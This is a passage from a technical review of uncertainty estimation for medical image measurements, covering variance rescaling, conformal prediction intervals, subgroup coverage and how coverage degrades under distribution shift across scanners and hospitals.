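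The bone-age images are X-rays, not CT scans, according to the dataset's records. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, which collected them, lists research on "pediatric hand radiographs" beside the downloads. *Bone age assessment based on deep neural networks* describes 12,611 radiographs for training, 1,425 for validation and 200 for testing. The training and test sets add up to exactly 12,811, so Laves and colleagues probably combined them. The mislabelling doesn't affect the calculations, but it would mislead a hospital checking which kind of scan the results apply to.

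Laves and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet, DenseNet and EfficientNet) with a variance output and Monte Carlo dropout. Their predictive variance was systematically too small. On the bone-age images, intervals that should have contained 90% of the reference values contained only about 50%.

In a Gaussian distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre and 50% within 0.674. If the bone-age errors were Gaussian and the predicted variances were all wrong by the same factor, the real standard deviations were about 1.645 ÷ 0.674, or 2.4, times the predicted ones, and the predicted variances were about a sixth of the real ones.

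Laves and colleagues judged calibration by the UCE. They wrote that σ scaling was "able to reliably recalibrate predictive uncertainty", and it left the accuracy unchanged. The conference paper reported this for all its experiments, but the 2021 paper's results for deep ensembles were mixed. One possible reason is that averaging several networks reduces the error on new images more than it reduces the predicted variance, so less correction is needed.

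Ensembles do not always avoid the problem, though. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* found that ensembles, dropout and test-time augmentation all drastically underestimated uncertainty when it treated their outputs as Gaussian.

Laves and colleagues also tested whether the corrected variances could be used to reject predictions with high uncertainty and to detect images that differed from the training data. They concluded that well-calibrated uncertainty makes both possible.

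σ scaling accounts for only part of the benefit, because it doesn't change the order of the X-rays by uncertainty. If a hospital sends the most uncertain 20% to a radiologist, it will send the same ones before and after scaling. Shifted images that stand out after scaling also stood out before it. Scaling matters when the hospital sets a limit in months. Suppose a radiologist reads every X-ray whose standard deviation exceeds 10 months, and the model's standard deviations are 2.4 times too small. Without scaling, the model would report 8.3 months for an X-ray whose standard deviation should be 20, and the radiologist would not read it.

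### Should the factor depend on the variance?

Rescaling by a single factor, s, fully corrects the predicted standard deviations only if they are all wrong by the same proportion. Suppose the predicted standard deviation is 2 for half the patients and 8 for the other half, but the real values are 4 and 8. The mean of z² is (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5, so s is 1.58. The corrected standard deviations are 3.2, which is still too small for the first group, and 12.6, which is now much too large for the second. The 95% intervals would contain about 88% of reference values in the first group and nearly all in the second. Overall coverage would be 94%, close to the intended 95% despite the errors in both groups.

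One remedy, described in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning*, is to fit a straight line to the variance:

corrected variance = a σ² + b.

The developer chooses a and b by minimising the NLL on the calibration set. With a = 0.8 and b = 12.8, predicted variances of 4 and 64 become 16 and 64, which is right for both groups. The constant b also sets a minimum variance, which helps if an overfitted network gives some images a variance so close to zero that no reasonable multiplier could correct it.

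Laves and colleagues tried a more flexible correction, an auxiliary model that takes the predicted variance and returns a corrected one. It overfitted on the smallest dataset, the breast tissue images, as the original network had.

In *Calibration of A Regression Network Based on the Predictive Variance* (2023), Frenkel and Goldberger developed a correction for medical images in which the amount of scaling depends on the predicted variance. The calibration set therefore determines a function instead of one number. A crude version would sort the calibration cases by predicted variance, divide them into groups and calculate s in each. In the example above, the factors would be 2 and 1. Frenkel and Goldberger report state-of-the-art results on a variety of image datasets and networks, with a guarantee that accuracy does not change.

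Rescaling leaves accuracy unchanged, as does any method that adjusts only the variance. It also keeps the cases in the same order of uncertainty if the corrected variance always rises with the predicted variance. Using separate factors for separate groups can reverse that order. For example, if a case just below a group boundary has its standard deviation doubled and one just above is left alone, the first can end up with the larger variance.

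Fitting a separate scaling factor for each group of cases requires more calibration cases than fitting one factor for all of them. With 300 cases, a single factor s has a standard error of about 4%. If the developer divides the same cases into ten equal groups, each group has 30 cases, and its factor has a standard error of about 13%. Separate factors are worthwhile only if the true factors differ between groups by more than that.

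Later evidence does not clearly favour the flexible methods. Jordahn and colleagues replaced the single factor with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls, and found no significant improvement. As described earlier, Levi and colleagues' comparison with Kuleshov's method, which also uses isotonic regression, gave mixed results even with about 6,000 calibration images.

Goldberger's group has since tested the choice again on medical images. *Clinical Measurements with Calibrated Instance-Dependent Confidence Interval* (Nizhar, Frenkel and Goldberger, 2026) compared ways of producing narrow intervals with a coverage guarantee. Predicting a Gaussian variance and then scaling it by conformal prediction, which sets the interval width from errors on the calibration set, worked better than quantile regression with a conformal correction. This supports learning a variance and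 rescaling it, but it is weaker evidence on whether the scaling should vary with the variance, because the reported comparison was between two ways of predicting the spread.

A developer with a few hundred calibration cases would probably do best to start with a single scaling factor and draw a reliability diagram on separate test cases. If the points lie close to the diagonal, a more complicated correction is unnecessary. If they cross it, the two-parameter line is a reasonable next step.

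### Learning the variance from new cases

Rescaling assumes that the network's predicted variances are useful once their scale is corrected. Jordahn and colleagues instead train the variance output on held-out cases, where the errors are realistic from the start. This resembles Nix and Weigend's second training stage, but uses a modern deep network and omits the joint training that followed.

Jordahn and colleagues first train a network to give accurate estimates and then freeze it. They fit a simple variance formula to the list of numbers that each layer of the network produces from an image, using the NLL on the held-out cases, and combine the resulting predictions. The estimates stay the same, and each new image still needs only one pass through the network.

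They use several layers because the last one may have lost information needed to predict the variance. Suppose that the shape of the bones determines the bone age and that blur affects only the size of the error. Training a network only to estimate bone age does not reward it for retaining information about blur, so a sharp X-ray and a blurred one may have the same features by the last layer. They would then get the same predicted variance, even after rescaling. Earlier layers are more likely to retain the difference.

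In the test closest to bone age estimation, the networks estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. All the methods had a mean absolute error of about 4.9 years, but their NLLs differed more, even though the developers had rescaled the variances of the competing methods on the same held-out data.

| Method | NLL (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Variance learned on held-out cases | 3.25 |
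| β-NLL | 3.32 |
| Plain NLL | 3.37 |
| Same variance for every photograph | 3.43 |
| Faithful regression | 3.60 |

Faithful regression did worse than a constant variance, which is surprising after its good performance in Stirn's tests. Jordahn and colleagues' explanation would fit, because this method prevents the variance from influencing what the shared layers learn. But a score this poor suggests that missing information wasn't the only problem, and the score was also the least stable across repeated runs.

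On a dataset of house prices, β-NLL had a clearly better NLL than learning the variance on held-out cases (0.43 against 0.52). But learning the variance this way needed surprisingly little data. For one molecular property, it still beat the networks that had learned the estimate and variance together when it had only 200 held-out cases. None of the datasets was medical, and 200 X-rays from one hospital might contain very few of the unusual hands for which the variance matters most.

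Either approach needs cases that were not used in training. Developers often use the same held-out set to decide when to stop training and to fit the variance, as Jordahn and colleagues did. The chosen network tends to do slightly better on those cases than on new ones, so the variance may still be a little too small. Measuring the final calibration requires a third set, used for neither purpose.

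### What one factor leaves unrepaired

σ scaling cannot make an uninformative variance informative. If a model gives every patient the same standard deviation, scaling produces a better constant. If the standard deviations are random, they remain random. Levi and colleagues showed this by scaling the output of an untrained variance branch, which stayed badly calibrated when they compared errors and variances in groups.

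Rescaling also does not correct a bias in the estimates. If a model's ejection fractions are all 8 points too high, its standardised errors are larger, so the scaling factor s increases and the intervals widen, but they remain centred 8 points too high. It would be better to subtract the average error first and calculate s from the remaining errors. This would not help much with the two models that Kabra and colleagues tested, because they overestimated low ejection fractions and underestimated high ones, so the errors partly cancel in the average. A patient near the 35% threshold would still have an estimate that is too high, even with a wider interval.

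The factor s also multiplies the aleatoric and epistemic variances equally, although they may be wrong by different amounts. Suppose the model correctly predicts an aleatoric variance of 16 for every image, but predicts an epistemic variance of 4 for an unusual hand when it should be 48. If nearly all the calibration images are ordinary hands with negligible epistemic variance, s will be close to 1. The unusual hand's standard deviation will then stay near √20, or about 4.5 months, when it should be 8.

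The right variance does not guarantee the right coverage. In the study of landmark localization, temperature scaling, a similar one-number correction applied to predicted probabilities, worked reasonably well on two datasets. On the third, a 3D dataset, the regions still contained the true landmark far too rarely. If the errors do not follow the assumed distribution, a developer who needs intervals with 90% coverage has to set the interval width directly from the errors on the calibration data.

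## What does an interval with a coverage guarantee promise a patient?

Conformal prediction sets interval widths directly from the errors on a calibration set. It guarantees average coverage without assuming that the errors are Gaussian or that the model is any good. The original version retrains the model for every possible value of the new measurement, which would take far too long with a deep network. Researchers therefore mostly use split conformal prediction, which trains the model once, on data kept separate from the calibration set. It has four steps:

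1. Choose a score that measures how badly an estimate μ fits a reference value y. The simplest is the absolute error, |y − μ|.
2. Calculate the score for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort the scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable share of misses. Call this score q.
4. For a new patient, include in the interval every value whose score would be q or less. With the absolute error, this is μ ± q.

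Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration X-rays and wants bone-age intervals with 90% coverage. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the hospital uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14 months, a child with an estimated bone age of 120 months gets an interval from 106 to 134 months.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. This is true if all 100 children are a random sample from the same population. It may not be true if the new child's X-ray comes from a different scanner, and it is false if the developer trained the model on the calibration X-rays, because the errors on those would be too small.

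If the cases are exchangeable, the new child's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted. The interval contains the reference value exactly when the new score is among the 90 smallest, so the chance that it does is 90 in 100.

When (n + 1)(1 − α) is not a whole number, rounding up makes the coverage slightly higher than the target. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models Under Label Noise* (Cohen, Goldberger and Tirer, 2025) gives the upper limit on coverage as 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 91% for 99 cases and a 90% target.

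The proof says nothing about accuracy. A model that estimated 120 months for every child would get the same guarantee, with much wider intervals.

### How much depends on the calibration set

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as patients. Once the hospital has chosen its 99 X-rays, q is fixed, and the share of future children whose intervals contain the reference value might be 87% or 93%. If no two scores are equal, this share follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, here 90 and 10. Its mean is 90% and its standard deviation is

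√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 101) = 0.030, or about 3 percentage points.

Nearly half of all possible calibration sets would give coverage below 90%. The next table shows how the variation in coverage shrinks as the set grows.

| Calibration cases | Score used | Standard deviation of coverage | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th smallest | 6.5 points | 74% to 99% |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 3.0 points | 83% to 95% |
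| 399 | 360th smallest | 1.5 points | 87% to 93% |
| 999 | 900th smallest | 0.9 points | 88% to 92% |

In *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi proves that split conformal methods come close to the desired coverage with high probability for the particular calibration set in use. A hospital that wants more certainty can use a larger calibration score as its cutoff, which widens the intervals. With 99 calibration cases, using the 95th smallest score gives a probability of about 97% that the coverage is at least 90%.

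Very small calibration sets cannot support the guarantee. *CUTE-MRI* used five patients to calibrate 90% intervals for ejection fraction. For five cases the formula gives k = 6 × 0.9 = 5.4, which rounds up to the sixth smallest score, but there are only five scores. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine cases. Using the largest of five scores guarantees only 5/6, or 83%, coverage. Coverage in the heart test was 85.7%, about what one would expect from this calculation, although the test set had only ten patients.

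### Three ways to score an error

The absolute error gives every patient an interval of the same width. To get wider intervals for harder images, one can divide the error by the predicted standard deviation:

score = |y − μ| ÷ σ, interval = μ ± qσ.

*A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), a radiotherapy paper, explains that an error on a case with low predicted uncertainty should count as more unusual than an equal error on a case with high predicted uncertainty. Like σ scaling, this method multiplies every standard deviation by the same number. But it takes that number from the sorted scores instead of their root mean square, so the coverage does not depend on a Gaussian assumption.

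Conformalised quantile regression starts from a network that predicts a lower quantile l and an upper quantile u. Its score is

score = the larger of l − y and y − u,

and its interval runs from l − q to u + q. Suppose the network predicts quantiles of 36% and 46% for an ejection fraction. If the reference value is 49%, the score is 3, because the value is 3 points outside the interval. If the reference is 40%, the score is −4, because the value is inside and 4 points from the nearer end. When q is positive, calibration widens every interval, and when q is negative, it narrows them.

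The scores can produce very different intervals with the same average coverage. In the earlier example, half the patients have clear scans with a real standard deviation of 3 points, and half have poor scans with a standard deviation of 8. Suppose the errors are Gaussian, the calibration set is very large, and the model reports half of each real standard deviation, 1.5 and 4 points. The quantile network makes the same mistake, so its 90% intervals extend only 2.5 and 6.6 points either side. In the last row, the model mistakenly gives the clear scans the larger standard deviation.

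| Score | Clear scans | Poor scans | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | ±10.3, coverage nearly 100% | ±10.3, coverage 80% | 10.3 |
| Error ÷ predicted standard deviation | ±4.9, coverage 90% | ±13.2, coverage 90% | 9.0 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | ±6.7, coverage 98% | ±10.8, coverage 82% | 8.8 |
| Error ÷ predicted standard deviation, wrong way round | ±27.3, coverage nearly 100% | ±10.3, coverage 80% | 18.8 |

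Every row has 90% overall coverage, including the one with the standard deviations reversed, so the guarantee is not evidence that the predicted variances are informative.

Conformalised quantile regression covers too few of the poor scans here because it adds the same 4.3 points to every interval, while the model made every interval too narrow by the same factor. It would do better if all the intervals were too narrow by the same number of points. One advantage of the method is that an interval can be longer on one side of the estimate.

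### Which score gives the shortest intervals?

Researchers usually compare conformal methods by average interval width, since they all have the same coverage guarantee. In tests on various medical imaging datasets and network designs, Nizhar and colleagues found that a Gaussian variance scaled by conformal prediction gave the shortest intervals, ahead of conformalised quantile regression. The Gaussian assumption affects only how the network learns the variance, so the guarantee holds even if the assumption is wrong.

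One plausible reason for the result is that extreme quantiles are hard to learn. Of 1,000 training images, only about 50 should have reference values below the 5% quantile, but all 1,000 errors help to train the variance.

A clinician needs more than intervals that are short on average. In the table above, quantile regression has the shortest average intervals but uneven coverage. A study that reports shorter intervals at equal overall coverage should also report coverage separately for easy and difficult images.

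Cohen and colleagues used the same combination as Nizhar's group to estimate age from hand and chest X-rays. (Goldberger is an author of both studies.) On the hand X-rays, the intervals had 90.1% coverage and an average width of 0.66 times the standard deviation of the children's ages. If that standard deviation is 40 months, the intervals average about 26 months wide. The value of q was 2.40, but correct Gaussian standard deviations would have needed only 1.645, so the network's predicted standard deviations were again too small.

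They mainly studied errors in the reference values. They added random noise to the calibration ages, with a standard deviation one fifth that of the ages. This raised q to 3.31 and the average width to 0.94, and the intervals contained 94.1% of the original ages. Conformal intervals therefore include the noise of the readings used for calibration, just as a learned variance includes the noise of the readings used for training.

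Cohen and colleagues also developed a correction that estimates what q would have been without the noise. It brought coverage back to 90.1% and the width down to 0.74. This width is puzzling, because the corrected q of 2.42 was almost the same as the original 2.40, and for a given model the width is proportional to q. The correction assumes that the noise has the same known distribution for every image, but real readers probably disagree more about unusual hands.

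### Measurements from an outline

Many measurements come from segmentation, in which a network outlines an organ or lesion and software calculates its area or volume. The scores above can be used for the area as for any other estimate. *COMPASS* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan, 2026) gets shorter intervals by using information about how the network draws the outline.

A segmentation network gives each pixel a number and marks the pixels with high enough numbers as lesion. The simpler version of COMPASS adds a constant b to all the numbers to make the outline grow, and subtracts b to make it shrink. The score for a calibration image is the smallest b for which the reference area lies between the areas of the two outlines. The method then chooses b from the sorted scores and applies it to each new image, and the areas of the smaller and larger outlines become the ends of that image's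 interval.

The same shift changes the area slightly if the lesion has a sharp edge and much more if the edge is blurred, so the interval adapts to the image. The fuller version, COMPASS-J, shifts features deeper in the network, in a direction that strongly affects the area.

Cheung and colleagues tested the methods on four kinds of image, with 100 random splits of the data. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals, in pixels of area:

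| Images | Absolute error | Error ÷ predicted spread | Conformalised quantile regression | COMPASS-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 3,509 | 4,223 | 3,879 | 3,160 |
| Skin lesions | 1,813 | 2,433 | 4,581 | 1,179 |
| Thyroid nodules | 3,076 | 3,311 | 5,603 | 2,444 |
| Polyps | 6,237 | 5,965 | 4,981 | 4,056 |

COMPASS-J's intervals were 10% to 35% shorter than those from the absolute error. The other results complicate the recommendation by Nizhar's group. Dividing by a predicted spread gave shorter intervals than quantile regression on only two of the four datasets, and the constant-width intervals were shorter than both on three. Another quantile method, which trained a network to draw lower and upper outlines, gave shorter intervals than the constant-width method on all four. The quality of the predicted spread may therefore matter more than the choice of score. Nizhar's group also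 used a different kind of network, one that estimates the measurement directly.

COMPASS depends on the network finding roughly the right object. If the network misses a lesion completely, only a very large shift could make the interval include the correct area. The method is also most efficient when the area rises steadily with the shift, as it did in these experiments. Otherwise, one has to check the areas at many shifts between −b and +b.

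Doctors and researchers also measure radiomic features, which describe a lesion's shape, brightness and texture. *ConRad* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan, 2026) applied conformalised quantile regression to 171 of these features across five sets of images. Its quantile models used the size and shape of the predicted outline, the brightness inside it, and the network's uncertainty about pixels near the edge.

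The average coverage was at least 90% for 170 of the measurements and 89.9% for the other. ConRad's intervals were on average 2% to 6% shorter than those of the best of three simpler methods for four of the datasets, and no shorter for the fifth, a set of endoscopy images. Uncertainty near the edge contributed most to this reduction. One of the simpler methods already used all the other information, so the comparison mainly shows what the edge information adds.

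Each of ConRad's guarantees applies to a single measurement. For thyroid nodules there were 40 measurements, so on average about four of a patient's intervals would miss the true value. A doctor who looked through all 40 for something unusual would need a guarantee that covered them jointly.

### Regions for landmarks

A landmark is a point on the anatomy, such as the tip of a bone, that doctors use to measure angles and distances. Its position has two or three coordinates, so its uncertainty is described by a region instead of an interval. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* compares several ways to construct this region.

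The simplest method is to calibrate each coordinate separately and combine the intervals into a box. For a 90% region in two dimensions, each interval can miss 5% of the time, so the box misses at most 10% of the time. In three dimensions, each interval can miss 3.3% of the time. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres in each of two directions, the box measures 7.8 by 7.8 millimetres, or about 61 square millimetres.

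An ellipse can be smaller than a box because it accounts for how the errors in the two directions are related. If the errors are independent, the 90% region is a circle of about 58 square millimetres, slightly smaller than the box's 61. If they have a correlation of 0.9, as might happen when the exact position along a slanting edge is unclear, the ellipse shrinks to 25 square millimetres while the box stays the same size.

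The study's own methods divide the image into blocks and predict how likely each block is to contain the landmark. The resulting region can have any shape, including two separate parts, which would be useful if the model gave two neighbouring vertebrae similar probabilities of being the right one. In tests on several two- and three-dimensional datasets, these methods consistently did better than existing conformal methods.

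*Automated C-Arm Positioning via Conformal Landmark Localization* (2025) uses such regions to help position a C-arm, an X-ray machine that moves around the patient during an operation. The paper includes a simulated procedure for removing a blood clot from the brain. The guarantee covers the location of a landmark, but not how often the whole procedure would succeed, which may depend on several landmarks in a row.

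### Why covering the pixels is not enough

Conformal methods can also produce an interval for every pixel of an image that a network has reconstructed from incomplete scan data. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC Quantile Uncertainty Training and Conformal Calibration for Imaging Inverse Problems*, train a network to output any quantile on request, then calibrate it by changing which quantiles they request. For MRI, their intervals were only 0.5% to 2.8% shorter than those from multiplying every pixel's interval by the same factor. Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, used such a factor for brain scans, and it rose from 1.31 for scans twice as fast as normal to 1.87 for scans ten times as fast. At four times normal speed, the correlation between interval width and actual error was 0.91 after blurring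 the maps of width and error, but 0.39 without blurring.

These intervals can show a radiologist which parts of an image to distrust, but high coverage is weak evidence that a measurement made from the image is accurate. An organ's volume depends mostly on the pixels at its edge. In an image of 100,000 pixels, the intervals could miss all 1,000 pixels along the edge and still cover 99% of the image.

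Pixel intervals also don't show how errors combine. If 10,000 pixels each have an error with a standard deviation of 1 unit, their intervals are the same whether the errors are independent or all equal, but the standard deviation of the total error is 100 units in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction*, compared two ways of calibrating intervals on CT scans of 40 radiotherapy patients, aiming for 90% coverage. When they calibrated the pixels and then calculated organ volumes from the upper and lower images, the intervals contained the correct volume only 22.5% of the time for the heart and never for the right lung. When they calibrated the volumes themselves, coverage was about 93% for both organs.

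Wider intervals would not necessarily have helped. In a second test, which measured fat in CT slices, the intervals from calibrated pixels were three times as wide as those from calibrated measurements, but they contained the correct value only 32% of the time. The software counts a pixel as fat if its brightness is within a certain range, so making every pixel brighter or darker can move fat pixels out of that range. The correct measurement therefore need not lie between the measurements from the brightest and darkest images. A developer who wants an interval for a volume should calibrate on volumes.

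### Ninety per cent of which patients?

The conformal guarantee applies to average coverage across patients. ConRad states that it does not imply the same coverage for every individual case or subgroup. Suppose one patient in ten has a low ejection fraction, and the intervals contain the reference value for only 60% of these patients. If they contain it for 93.3% of the others, overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee would hold even though the intervals miss the reference value for 40% of the patients who might need a defibrillator.

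The misses can also all be on the same side. Suppose a model's ejection fractions are 8 points too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. Calibrating on the absolute error gives 90% intervals of ±11.8 points. Practically every miss is then a patient whose reference value lies below the interval, which is the dangerous direction when deciding whether the value is under 35%.

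Calibrating the two ends separately, as the 2024 study of CT scans did, solves this problem. The true value then falls beyond each end about 5% of the time. For the biased model, the interval would run from 12.9 points below the estimate to 3.1 points below it. It would be less than half as wide as before and would exclude the estimate, which is a clear sign of bias.

Coverage can also fall when someone selects patients according to their intervals. The CUTE-MRI system stops a scan once the interval for the measurement is narrow enough. When it stopped scans measuring knee cartilage volume, the intervals contained the reference value in only 61.1% of cases, against a target of 90%. The calibration set had only ten knees, but its size is unlikely to explain the shortfall. Using the largest of ten scores as the threshold should give an average coverage of 91%, and fewer than one calibration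 set in a hundred would give a true coverage as low as 61%.

The stopping rule is a likely cause. Some intervals are narrow because the measurement is precise, and others because the model's uncertainty estimate is too low. Stopping at the first narrow interval favours both kinds. Calibration was still worthwhile, because the system stopped much earlier without it. In the heart scans, calibration reduced the average error in ejection fraction at stopping from 16.5 points to 5.9.

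### Why no method can guarantee it for everyone

A patient would prefer a 90% guarantee that holds among people with exactly the same scan. Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that this is impossible without further assumptions, unless the intervals are too wide to be useful. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* cites their result as a reason to look for a guarantee between average and individual coverage.

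The reason is that no two scans are identical. Suppose two populations differ only in the bone ages of children whose scans are almost exactly like one particular child's. Those bone ages are near 120 months in one population and near 20 in the other. Such scans are so rare that a calibration set would almost certainly contain none, so it would look the same for both populations. A method that guaranteed 90% coverage for this child in either population would have to include both 120 and 20 in the interval most of the time. The same argument applies to any other value, so the interval would have to include every possible bone age.

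Doctors rule out the second world because they expect similar hands to have similar bone ages. That is sensible, but the conformal guarantee does not need this assumption. A method that uses it can give better intervals for individuals, but their individual coverage is only as reliable as the assumption.

Dividing by a predicted standard deviation is a compromise. The average guarantee holds even if the predicted variances are wrong, and if they are right, coverage is also about right for individual patients. *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability* uses a similar combination for brain age, the age a brain appears to have on a scan.

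The coverage guarantee in *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability* (2023) is an average over new subjects, so it does not establish the single-subject probability in the title. The part of the interval that is specific to one person comes from the predicted quantiles, which have no guarantee.

### Calibrating by group

A developer can guarantee coverage for each group of patients by sorting the calibration cases into groups, such as clear and poor scans, and finding a separate q for each. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and the same proof applies within each group. In the earlier example, it would give intervals of ±4.9 points for clear scans and ±13.2 for poor ones, even with the absolute error as the score and no predicted variance.

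Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer calibration cases per group. If a hospital divides 399 cases equally among 21 groups, each group has 19, and the standard deviation of coverage within a group rises from 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine cases in the group, and a finite 95% interval requires at least 19. The groups that most need separate calibration, such as children with rare growth disorders, are often the smallest.

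Duchi examines a less rigid approach that fits a quantile regression to the scores on held-out cases and aims for approximately correct coverage in each group of interest. This can help when groups overlap, as when a young patient from a small hospital has a poor scan. Calibrating separately for every combination of groups would quickly leave too few cases in each.

The developer must also be able to assign a new patient to a group before knowing the reference value. A hospital can group patients by age, scanner, image quality or the model's own estimate, but not by their reference ejection fraction. If a model overestimates low ejection fractions, some patients with a reference value of 32% will have an estimate of 40% and be grouped with patients whose reference value is 40%. The guarantee holds on average for that group, but coverage may still be much lower for the patients at 32% than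 for the rest.

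## Does the uncertainty hold on new scanners, hospitals and patient groups?

Calibration shows how large a model's errors were on past patients. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. A new scanner, a different imaging protocol, sicker patients or a different age range can all cause it.

Suppose a bone-age model's errors have a standard deviation of 6 months and the model reports this correctly. Its 90% intervals extend 1.645 × 6, or 9.9 months, either side of the estimate. The hospital then installs a new X-ray machine, and the standard deviation of the errors doubles to 12 months while the model still reports 6. The intervals now extend only 9.9 ÷ 12 = 0.82 real standard deviations either side, so coverage falls to

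Φ(0.82) − Φ(−0.82) ≈ 59%.

The reported value can stay at 6 because the network learned to predict variance only from its training errors. If the new machine sharpens bone edges in a way that makes the estimate less accurate, the network has not learned to assign such edges a large variance.

Recalibrating on X-rays from the old machine would not help, however many were used. The variances were already right for that machine, so the scaling factor would be 1. The conformal guarantee fails too, because the old and new X-rays are not exchangeable.

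The predicted uncertainty can fall when the error rises. *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction*, a chemistry paper, compares two kinds of unfamiliar material. The average error was 47 degrees on the first kind and 96 on the second, but the predicted spread fell from 66 degrees to 38. On the second kind, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time contained it only 24% of the time.

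A new machine may also shift every estimate in the same direction. If the bone-age errors keep their standard deviation of 6 months but gain a bias of 10.4 months, the root mean squared error is again 12 months, and coverage is only about 46%.

Coverage can fall when the mix of images changes, even if the errors on each kind of image stay the same. In the earlier example of heart scans, intervals of ±10.3 points covered nearly all the clear scans and 80% of the poor ones, or 90% overall when the two were equally common. At a hospital where 80% of the scans are poor, the same intervals would cover 84%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a similar problem for diagnoses, where a change in how common each disease is can break the coverage guarantee. Variances that correctly distinguish clear from poor scans would prevent this loss of coverage,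 but they would not help with the new X-ray machine.

### The 2023 benchmark

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) ran the best-known test of these problems in image regression in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* They assembled eight datasets, four of them medical, and added variants of the two synthetic ones, including versions without any shift. They tested five methods that give an interval for every image and five that can withhold an estimate.

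Before testing, they adjusted every method's intervals to have exactly 90% coverage on held-out images from the original source. The table gives the coverage on the test images for four of the methods.

| Images | What changed | Constant width (conformal) | Quantile regression | Gaussian variance | Ensemble of five Gaussian networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic cells | Nothing | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
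| Brain tumours (MRI) | Only the patients | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% |
| Skin lesions | Austria to Australia | 71% | 72% | 80% | 82% |
| Heart ultrasound | Contracted to full ventricles | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| Stained tissue | Hospital and staining procedure | 84% | 68% | 59% | 55% |

The heart test is harsher than anything a hospital is likely to do. The networks learned to estimate left ventricle volume only from frames in which the ventricle had contracted, but the test used frames in which it was full. The skin and tissue tests are more realistic, and coverage fell well below 90% there too. The small shortfall for brain tumours may be partly chance, since the thousands of test images are slices from only about 100 patients' scans.

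The tissue results are the most surprising. On the original images, the Gaussian intervals were wider on average than the constant ones (1,212 pixels of nucleus area against 994), yet on the new images they had much lower coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain this. The networks may have predicted a small variance for images with the unfamiliar stain, making the Gaussian intervals too narrow there, which cannot happen when the width is constant.

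In two series of synthetic tests, coverage dropped with each increase in the shift. Ensembles did best overall on the real images, though the tissue test was a clear exception.

In an earlier study, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) measured the coverage of 95% intervals on nine regression datasets without any shift. Ensembles and dropout fell short even there, partly because their intervals came only from the spread of the estimates. Kompa and colleagues tested shifted data only for image classification, where a model outputs a set of possible labels instead of an interval. The sets grew as the images became more distorted, but on the harder tasks they didn't grow enough to maintain coverage.

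### Tests at other hospitals since then

Gustafsson's images were only 64 pixels across and the networks used a standard older design, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. But newer studies find similar drops in coverage. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), the average coverage of 95% intervals fell to between 40% and 75% under the hardest shift, and none of the 11 methods was consistently best. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* tested four conformal methods on photographs of the retina. With a target of 90%, coverage for one network was 91–94% on the original dataset and 66–77% on another. The output was a disease grade, which is ordered but not continuous.

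Few recent medical studies seem to test intervals for a continuous measurement at an outside site. The closest large example is *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples* (2026), in which Chen, Seidlitz and colleagues studied the thickness of a part of the brain's cortex that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. A reference interval is the range expected in healthy people of a given age and sex. It describes the population rather than a model's error, but it can fail in the same way. The researchers fitted 95% intervals to scans from a 1-tesla MRI scanner and applied them to healthy people in another study, which used 3-tesla scanners. About 54% of those people fell outside the intervals, instead of the expected 5%.

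Intervals fitted to scans from 22 sites transferred much better to the same 3-tesla study. In one run, only 2.4% of the healthy people fell outside them. The intervals were slightly too wide, so they flagged fewer of the patients with Alzheimer's disease: 8.5%, compared with 22.1% after local recalibration.

*From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability* gives a more optimistic result for a brain-age model trained on German scans and tested on four other datasets. The paper reports that the coverage guarantee held for every participant, but shows this only in a supplementary figure. However, the guarantee does not apply to people from a different source. On one of the outside datasets, the typical error was 4.4 years, compared with 2.9 in cross-validation. If errors were Gaussian, intervals just wide enough for 90% coverage in cross-validation would cover only about 73% of people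 in that dataset. The paper describes the calibrated intervals as conservative, so extra width may have made up the difference.

Errors do not always increase this much. *OpenMAP-BrainAge* (2025) reports that its model was about as accurate on an outside group of healthy people as on the original data, while the average errors of most competing models rose by 0.14 to 0.61 years. If a model's average error rose from 4 to 4.61 years, its 90% intervals, left unchanged, would cover about 85% of people.

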